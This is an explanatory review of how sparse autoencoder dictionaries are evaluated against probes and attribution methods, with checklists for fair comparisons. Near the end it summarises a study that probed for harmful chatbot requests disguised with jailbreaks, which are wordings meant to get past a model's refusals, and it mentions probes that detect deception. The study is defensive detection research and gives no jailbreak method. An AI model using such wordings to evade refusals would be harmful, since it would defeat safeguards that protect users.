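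The cutoff also affects experiments on how latents influence each other. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five pairs of TopK autoencoders on neighbouring layers. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the next layer's latent strengths. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, which have no such cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. Much of a latent's apparent effect on later latents can therefore come from the autoencoder's cutoff.

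### Recovering known features

A direct test of premise 3 needs data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0, values nobody knows for a real network.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

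In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 1 in 16. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common. In this setup, the most common tenth of the features produce about 63% of all feature activity, so a dictionary can have a low squared error while missing nearly all the rest.

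TopK's near-perfect result in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the other architectures failed because their looser sparsity constraints allow more alternative solutions. The four latents that rebuilt A, B and C earlier, pointing right, left, up and down, are a simple example of such a solution.

This test used 32 times as many features as dimensions, while earlier tests on artificial data typically used about twice as many. It also made the features independent, which real features aren't. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.83 between a feature and its nearest latent. The other architectures averaged 0.31 to 0.50, though they still explained 77% to 89% of the variance. These results contradict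 premise 3 as far as reconstruction is concerned, but they don't show how many features a dictionary recovers from a real network.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with three controls:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder is trained as usual.
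- In the *partly frozen decoder*, the directions also start out random but can move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder is again trained as usual.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's directions are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Each version had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens, using the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Readability was measured as in SAEBench, using 200 latents and 100 test texts for each. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK dictionary and 0.87 to 0.88 for the version with a partly frozen decoder.

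The table shows three other measures. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates positive from negative examples of a concept, such as sentiment, then trains a probe on it. Chance performance is 0.5. The editing test copies some latent strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

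| BatchTopK dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the controls score 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, but the two scores come from different controls. The partly frozen decoder is the closest match overall, while the two fully frozen versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. TopK dictionaries showed a similar pattern, so TopK's success on artificial data didn't carry over.

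Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a partly frozen latent could reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If so, high scores don't require latents to point along the network's features, and premise 3 is false.

However, a partly frozen decoder isn't really random, because training can still align its directions with features far better than chance would. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, and it reduced explained variance to 0.69 and editing to 0.68.

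The readability and probing scores are also weak evidence about the decoder, because they depend on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls had a trained encoder. Training made a large difference in the frozen-encoder control, which bears most directly on readability. Only about 30% of that control's latents had a readability score above 0.7.

The evidence that the controls match trained dictionaries is also mixed on the other measures. Across two architectures and three layers in two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries and the controls all scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones.

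One defense of trained dictionaries is that groups of latents, rather than single latents, represent features. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer latents one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the best five latents for each concept, and trained dictionaries outperformed the best control by only 3.0% to 7.9%.

The experiments show that a good score isn't enough evidence that a dictionary has found features. A score is more informative if it clearly exceeds each control's score on the same test. The experiments don't show that trained dictionaries failed to find features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

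### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight-scrambling test for attribution maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of the same models. To measure readability, they gave a language model a latent's description and had it judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text.

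At the smallest model size, readability was lower for the random networks, but the gap narrowed at larger sizes, and the scores overlapped at 6.9 billion weights. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and readability fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random networks score well. Even a random network represents a word consistently unless the word's vector changes at each occurrence, so a latent can learn to respond to that word and a description can capture it. Such a latent may describe the random network accurately, since the network carries information about the word, but the latent's readability isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

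Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads across tokens. This measure, entropy, is 0 bits if a latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

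The control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that average readability scores can't show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Different seeds, different latents

If a network has one correct list of features and autoencoders find it, two training runs should return the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

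Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, so some latents recur much more reliably than others. The network may have more features than a dictionary can hold, and the latents that don't recur could be rare features that few runs find. They could also be products of the starting weights.

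*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more favourable explanation, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* summarises it. Latents that change between runs carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. For example, two runs might learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane. The plane would then be a reproducible fact about the network, but the choice of directions within it would be partly arbitrary. This is a good reason to use dictionaries to describe activation space, but it doesn't justify treating any one of the unstable latents as a feature.

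Training on more data also makes latents more consistent between runs. In BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched those from a run on 500 million tokens rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full run at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the latents have stopped changing. Even with more data, runs may still disagree if several different dictionaries fit equally well.

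Massive activations can make the latents with the largest effects on the model less reliable than other latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Suppose PC1 is horizontal and an activation of (6, 0) lies along it. One latent pointing along PC1 can rebuild the activation at strength 6. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also rebuild it, at strength 5 each, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise strength, so both solutions are equally good if they use no more than k latents, and different runs find different combinations. Deleting the first latent of the pair leaves (3, −4), which has a large vertical part that the original activation lacked. The model's predictions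 may then get much worse, even though the deleted latent's vertical part only cancelled the other's.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its total strength is 6 instead of 10. When a small L1 penalty was added to TopK on GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 latents recurred, up from 6.4%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Subtracting PC1 before training also raised the share in the affected models, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing dictionaries, researchers can exclude latents that partly align with PC1 when ranking. The two Gemma 2 models didn't have the problem, probably because PC1 accounts for less of their variance.

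These fixes make the top of the ranking more reliable, but even after Delisle and Tan removed PC1, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred across whole dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred.

Matching latents may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends ablating both members of a matched pair and comparing the effects on the output. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, the share of pairs that passed this test was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6.

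## What makes a comparison fair

Nobody has a list of a network's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against, so researchers often compare the dictionary with an older method on some task. Suppose a linear probe on a model's activations detects sarcasm with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on a few of the autoencoder's latents reaches 0.88. There are weak premises behind both the conclusion that the dictionary failed and the objection that the comparison was unfair because the dictionary was trained without labels.

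### "The probe won, so the dictionary failed"

1. The probe predicted the property better than the latents did on new data.
2. Both methods had the same data, labels, layer and tuning, so the dictionary caused the gap.
3. If the dictionary had found the network's features, a few latents would have predicted the property as well as the probe.
4. So the dictionary didn't find the network's features.

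Premise 2 is often false, and a mismatch in any of these conditions can produce a gap by itself. But premise 3 is doubtful even when all the conditions match. Suppose a network has a separate feature for each of 50 equally common sports, but none for sport in general. A perfect dictionary has 50 latents, one per sport. The best 16 latents together detect 32% of texts about sport. A linear probe can add up all 50 directions and detect all of these texts, so it scores higher even though the dictionary has no faults.

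*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, using 16 or 128 latents at a time. A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, argues that even an ideal dictionary might do worse in this comparison than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation. Some tasks may need many features, as in the sports example. For others, such as judging whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first, the network may have no linear feature at all. A dense probe can still combine many weakly related features.

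This objection doesn't apply to artificial data in which the properties to detect are the features themselves. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), probes trained on labelled activations had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. A perfect autoencoder would have matched the probes, so this gap does count against the autoencoder.

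When sparse autoencoder latents do worse than a probe on a real network, the result supports only the conclusion that that many latents from that layer detect the property less well than the probe does. This is enough for someone who only needs a detector.

### "The dictionary had no labels, so the contest was unfair"

1. The probe learned from labels and the dictionary didn't.
2. A contest is fair only if both methods have the same information.
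3. So the contest was unfair, and the probe's win shows nothing about the dictionary.

Premise 1 holds for training the dictionary, but researchers often use labels afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them. Both steps used the same labels as the ordinary probe.

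Whether premise 2 holds depends on the purpose. Someone with 1,000 labelled examples who needs a detector should use whatever works best, even if one method could have done part of its work without the labels. The dictionary also has information that the probe lacks, since it has usually been trained on millions of unlabelled activations.

How researchers choose latents can change the result more than the dictionary does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored the same dictionaries with each latent chosen either by its written description or by its AUC on labelled examples. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which covers 500 concepts, the average AUC is 0.695 with descriptions and 0.917 with labels. Choosing by labels shrinks the gap to a probe trained on labelled examples from 0.245 to 0.023.

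A comparison that uses labels to choose latents should also use them to choose among the alternatives. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to choose the best latent for each class, and did the same with coordinates of the representation on which it had trained the dictionaries. The coordinates did better in all 18 settings. Without that control, the latents' scores might have been credited to sparse training.

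A comparison can also measure how much the labels contribute. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) keeps the data splits and the dictionary fixed and varies only whether latents are chosen at random, by clusters found without labels, or by the true labels. Human tags count as labels in such a comparison, so Jørgensen and Hansen's latents, which got their names from tagged posts, are not label-free.

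### A shared question

A probe and a set of latents can both predict the same label, but a heatmap and a latent don't produce results of the same kind. For the small network at (1, 0.5, 1), integrated gradients gives x3 a score of 0, while a good dictionary has a strongly active latent that tracks x3. These results don't conflict, because only the integrated gradients score is about the network's output.

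We can compare them by turning both into predictions about the same event, such as whether the output will change when x3 goes from 1 to 0. The score of 0 suggests that it won't. To get a prediction from the dictionary, we can delete the latent for x3 and rerun the network, which also suggests no change. But this takes an extra run of the network, which we could have used to change x3 directly, without either method. A fair test has to count the runs and include direct ablation as a competitor.

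*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP and integrated gradients to classifiers that take dictionary latents as inputs. When the classifier is linear, the integrated gradients score of a latent is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. SHAP with independent replacement gives the same formula, using the average of its reference examples as the reference, so the two methods differ only when their references do. A fair test of the dictionary keeps the attribution method fixed and replaces the latents with neurons or PCA components.

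Another shared task is to help people predict what a classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied images with explanations and then predicted the classifier's decisions. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each image without using the classifier. The second group was included in case any map, even an uninformative one, made people pay more attention. Participants who saw these maps predicted less accurately than those who saw no explanation, so a method that beats only these maps may still be no better than no explanation.

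A fair comparison also gives the judge each method's output in the same form. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, in a way that revealed whether a network relied on the caption or the picture. Fifty people judged from heatmaps which mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's own method calculates a score for each concept, so nobody had to interpret a picture to get its answer. The heatmaps may still have contained the answer, even though people couldn't get it from them. Measuring the share of each heatmap that fell on the caption would have shown whether they did.

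### Layer, token and pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for every task because the ordinary probes did best there on average. The commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objects that using a fixed layer hurts sparse probes more than dense ones. The network might represent the property being probed with one or two features at some other layer. At layer 20, a dense probe can combine many weak signals, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't use them all.

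According to a reply, the choice does favour dense probes somewhat, but it probably did not make a big difference. Trying every method at a range of layers, as suggested in the comment, would settle the matter but requires a dictionary for each layer.

Letting each method use a different layer causes another problem if the methods don't have the same layers to choose from. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for steering a model's output language in which difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations, with layer 20 selected, and 42.3 on latents, with layer 25 selected. They conclude that the first procedure as a whole worked better, but that the gap can't be attributed to the dictionary alone because the available layers and the selection also differed.

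The tokens a probe can use can matter as much as the layer it reads. Kantamneni and colleagues first gave all probes only the last token, and probes on latents beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token and could miss earlier evidence. The researchers then added attention-pooled probes on the original activations and chose between pooled and last-token versions for both latents and activations. The latents' win rate fell to 8.7%.

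A fair comparison gives each method a form of pooling that suits it and the same opportunity to use the whole text. Treating both sides identically can be unfair. An earlier comparison that slightly favoured latents took the maximum over tokens for both the latents and the raw coordinates of the activation. This suits latents, which are never negative. But if a feature lowers one coordinate of the residual stream to −5 at the relevant token, and that coordinate is 0 everywhere else, the maximum is 0 and pooling discards the evidence.

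### Search size

The more latents a dictionary has, the more likely it is that some will match a label by luck. Suppose we have 20 examples, ten positive and ten negative, and 65,536 latents that guess at random. The probability that one latent gets at least 18 right is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0002

where 190, 20 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 18, 19 and 20 right. Multiplying by 65,536 gives about 13 latents. Each would seem to detect the property with at least 90% accuracy, but on new examples they would average 50%.

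| Number of candidates | Expected with at least 18 of 20 right | Expected with at least 36 of 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.46 | 0.0002 |
| 65,536 | 13.2 | 0.006 |
| 1,048,576 | 211 | 0.10 |

The top row is for the raw coordinates of a layer with 2,304 dimensions. Searching them is much less likely to produce a lucky match than searching the dictionary's latents, so comparing the best latent with the best coordinate on the same 20 examples favours the dictionary. Doubling the number of examples nearly eliminates the problem. Real latents don't behave like coin flips, and one that is never active gets exactly ten examples right, but the expected number of lucky matches still grows with the number of candidates.

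A dense probe with 2,304 weights can usually fit 20 random labels too, so neither method's score means much until we test it on examples not used for fitting or selection. People sometimes call correlations inflated by selection "voodoo correlations", after the title of a paper by Vul and colleagues. *Selective Correlations* (2014) notes that the bias shrinks as samples grow but arises whenever selection isn't independent of the data used for the estimate.

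Cross-validation doesn't correct for selection if we choose the latent before splitting the data. Suppose we choose one of the 13 lucky latents using all 20 examples, then split the examples into five groups and average its accuracy over them. The average is still at least 90%, because we used every group to choose the latent. Delisle and Tan avoid this by choosing the latents again within each training split. They also report results for randomly chosen active latents, averaged over five draws, which shows how much the selection adds.

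If the aim is to list the latents related to a property, one can instead limit the share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels beyond what the latents already provide. A logistic regression then gets all the latents and all the copies. If W is the size of a latent's weight minus the size of its copy's weight, the procedure selects latents with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

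(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

A useless latent should lose to its copy about as often as it beats it, so the numerator estimates how many latents were selected by chance. For sentiment in film reviews, the method selected 129 of 512 latents from Pythia-70M. The threshold allows at most 11 latents to lose to their copies by that margin, since 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 is just over 0.1.

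Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow from the test, because a latent can also fail when the sample is too small or when the regression gives its weight to a similar latent. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, and its guarantee assumes that a normal distribution describes them well, which is doubtful for latents that are often exactly zero.

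### Tuning and cost

Trying more settings of a method tends to raise its best score, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each setting's test score varies by luck with a standard deviation of 0.02. If we try one setting of the first method and report the best test score from ten settings of the second, the second will score about 0.03 higher on average.

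Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each kind of probe and chose among them on validation data, but other parts of their setup were unequal. Some choices favored the ordinary probes, which came in five types, including decision trees and MLPs, while the latents had only logistic regression. The researchers also used the layer where the ordinary probes did best. Another choice favored the latents, because the researchers picked the dictionaries and the number of latents partly by their test scores, which they acknowledge as a slight leak. It's hard to say how large either bias is.

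Effort is harder to match than the number of settings, since researchers naturally spend more time on the method they hope will win. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the team built a stronger baseline, even though the researchers wanted the autoencoders to win. Their paper also discusses a more positive study that improved the latents in several ways but compared them only with last-token probes. The researchers accept that more work on latents might change their own result, but ask for equal work on the alternatives.

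Whether a dictionary saves time over probes depends on how many questions it is used to answer. Suppose the dictionary takes 100 hours to train and 0.1 hours to use for each question, while collecting labels and training a probe takes 0.6 hours per question. The dictionary saves time only after 200 questions. A ready-made dictionary saves time from the first question. A test on one property can't measure this benefit, and leaving out the training time exaggerates it.

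A test with known properties also doesn't measure how well a method helps people discover unknown ones. In the post, the researchers found problems in datasets by reading latent descriptions, then found the same problems with ordinary probes. But they say that the latents made the work considerably easier, and that their probe-based method might miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most relevant. They suggest that dictionaries might do best on a benchmark that required many such investigations in little time.

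### Metrics, judges and concepts

Some metrics favour one method by design. In the layer with three features in a plane, exactly one feature is active at a time. If each method may use one direction per input, PCA explains 50% of the variance and a dictionary explains 100%, because the dictionary can pick a different direction for each input. If we count stored directions instead, PCA explains all the variance with two, while the dictionary needs three. Both counts are valid, so reporting only one partly determines which method looks better.

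Judges can introduce bias if they know the answer. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have known quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tested whether several interpretability methods could reveal them. For two of the methods, a language model that didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the method's output, and a separate judge scored the guess. For two others, the researchers skipped the guess and measured how much of the output was relevant to the quirk. A judge who already knows the quirk is about Italian food can much more easily notice that "pasta" is relevant. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models under one method, but not for ranking the methods against each other.

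The study also found that results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the quirk into each model, even when the models showed it about equally often. A comparison on one model with one planted behaviour could therefore give a different result if the researchers had trained in the same behaviour another way.

Human-chosen concepts cause a subtler bias. A dictionary may split a concept among several latents, as in the sports example, and a score that matches each concept to one latent counts this as failure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared latents from vision models with concepts that people had marked in images. Matching a group of latents to each concept consistently worked better than matching just one. But chance matches are easier to find with larger groups, so an evaluation should limit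 group size and test the matches on fresh data.

### Supervised dictionaries as a ceiling

A low score on a human-chosen concept can mean that the dictionary is poor or that the network doesn't organise its activations around that concept. To separate these explanations, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) first uses labels to build a dictionary for the chosen concepts. If that dictionary works, the concepts can describe the network's activations, and the dictionary's score is a reference point for dictionaries trained without labels.

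They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. The direction for each value is a difference between averages:

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − overall average activation

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, one subtracts u(Mary) from the activation and adds u(Anna). Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently in the data. For other data, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions together by regression.

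They then apply three tests to both kinds of dictionary:

- *Reconstruction.* Replace the activations with their reconstructions and check whether the model can still do the task. Then remove the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the reconstruction error, and check whether the model fails.
- *Control.* Change an attribute by editing a few dictionary elements, and compare the model's answer with its answer when the whole activation comes from a sentence that really has the new value.
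- *Interpretation.* Check whether simple descriptions in terms of the attributes predict when each latent is active, and whether the latents that match an attribute are the ones that control it.

The control test doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents. A search chooses at most k latents to remove from the original activation or add from the target activation, to bring the two as close together as possible. Because the search can choose different latents for each sentence, the only penalty for a dictionary that splits "Mary" into several latents is that each one counts towards k.

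The scores can be put on a scale from the result with no edit to the result with the supervised dictionary. If an edit succeeds 10% of the time with no change to the activation, 60% with latents and 85% with supervised directions, the latents achieve (60 − 10)/(85 − 10), or 67%, of the supervised directions' improvement. The scale also shows which tests can't separate good dictionaries from bad ones. For the repeated name, the unedited model already agreed with the target answer most of the time, which left little room for improvement.

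Supervised directions passed all the tests, and swapping a single direction produced the target answer in over 80% of cases. But their perfect interpretation score was guaranteed because each direction is defined to represent an attribute value, so it would be unfair to count that score as an advantage over the latents.

"Ceiling" is also slightly too strong a word, because a dictionary trained without labels could in principle do better than a supervised one. Its latents can vary in strength, while a supervised direction always has the same strength. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task in one model and didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively. They also warn that a dictionary might use equally good concepts that nobody thought to test, in which case the tests would underrate it.

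### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues test whether a new method helps someone who already has several good ones. For each task, they choose the existing method with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on test data. Then they add the probes on latents to the options, choose again, and calculate how much the test AUC has changed.

Here is an invented example with two tasks and one existing method:

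| Task | Ordinary probe, validation | Ordinary probe, test | Latents, validation | Latents, test | Change in test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | +0.03 |

The latents have the higher validation score on both tasks, so we choose them for both, and the average change is +0.005. If we had chosen by test score, we would have kept the ordinary probe for the first task and reported an average gain of 0.015. Choosing by test score can never make a larger toolkit look worse, so even a method that guesses at random will seem to help if it gets lucky on a few tasks. During the research itself, latents seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers chose the method by validation score.

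The design has its own weaknesses. Kantamneni and colleagues added probes from dictionaries of three widths, with two different numbers of latents. Each extra probe makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation data by luck and replace a better method, and they acknowledge that this may put the latents at a disadvantage. Adding the same number of probes on random directions would show how large that effect is. When there were very few examples, several methods also had perfect validation scores, so the scores could not distinguish between them, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the latents.

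The quiver also relies on the validation data resembling the test data. They don't when the training labels contain deliberate errors or the test texts come from a different source, so in those cases the researchers compared one probe on latents directly with logistic regression.

A new method can produce a change of zero without being worse than the existing ones. Adding latents that made exactly the same predictions as the best existing probe would change nothing, even if they were easier to understand. The quiver measures whether adding a method improves predictions, which is the right test for choosing a detector but not for judging whether a dictionary has found the network's features.

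### Checklist: dictionary against attribution

- Choose one question that both methods can answer, such as which changes to the input will change the output. Decide in advance how to turn a heatmap and a set of latents into answers.
- Explain the same output on the same inputs. Report the reference input and the way of removing parts, and try more than one of each.
- Give both methods the same number of runs of the network, and include direct ablation as a competitor.
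- Keep the reconstruction error when editing latents.
- Include a random ranking, a map that doesn't depend on the network, and a dictionary with random directions.
- Present both methods' results to judges in a similar form, without revealing the right answer.
- To test the dictionary itself, apply one attribution method to its latents, to neurons and to PCA components.

### Checklist: dictionary against probe

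- State whether the aim is to detect a known property, discover unknown ones, or find what the network uses. The last aim also requires interventions.
- Use the same training, validation and test examples. Count every label, including those used to choose or name latents.
- Use the same layer and tokens, or let each method choose from the same options on validation data. Allow both to use the whole text.
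- Report how many latents the search covered. Repeat the selection within each training split, and keep the test data for the end.
- Apply the same selection to raw coordinates and to random latents.
- Try the same number of settings for each method, and include difference in means and an attention-pooled probe.
- Vary the number of latents, so that a property spread over several of them doesn't count as missing.
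- Report the cost of labels and training, and the number of questions that share it.

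## What direct comparisons have found

Researchers have mostly compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two kinds of task, detecting a concept named in advance and steering a model towards one. The autoencoders' latents have usually done worse at both. The case for them is stronger when the aim is to find something nobody had thought to look for, but tests of this use have also had the weakest controls.

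### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks, ranging from spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence to telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, a probe on sparse autoencoder latents had the best validation score on 14 of the tasks. Adding these probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test AUC.

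The researchers had not expected latents to win with plenty of clean data. They thought latents might help when the data are poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful directions has less room to learn accidents of the training set. They tested four kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain on average |
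| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain on average |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels corrupted | No meaningful gain on average |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated, altered or made harder (8 tasks) | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the researchers' hypothesis. In the "living room" task, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of them. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its meaning was therefore narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms", suggests, unlike some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to a concept in several languages.

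Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUC on the shifted tasks. For three of these tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it, and didn't help on the third. The ranking could also be wrong. For "living room", the latent ranked last, described as responding to scientific equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, although all eight did poorly.

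The choice of sparse autoencoder doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers got similar results on Llama-3.1-8B, though they didn't repeat the test with shifted data there. On Gemma-2-2B, they also compared eight versions of the sparse autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer versions were slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sparse autoencoders with more active latents per token gave better probes, and the main tests already used those with the most active latents.

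In the earlier experiment, attention-pooled probes cut the latents' win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%. The paper reports that the experiment used 60 datasets, but these percentages match 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If the total was 46, the better baseline changed the winner on five tasks.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a practical task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. To test generalisation, they used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

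A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single sparse autoencoder latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had predicted they would do better.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to detect it. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack some relevant concepts, or it may represent misleading patterns as neatly as relevant ones.

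They also found that the dictionary's reconstructions left out something that mattered mainly for generalisation, so the limit on the number of latents wasn't the only problem. They trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction of each activation and compared it with a probe on the original activation. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations reduced the drop on the unfamiliar prompts to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between the latents and the linear probe.

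This task could show that latents were worse than a linear probe, but hardly that they were better, because the probe's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. The task also tested only one concept. However, Smith and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which linear probes also beat latents at detecting deception.

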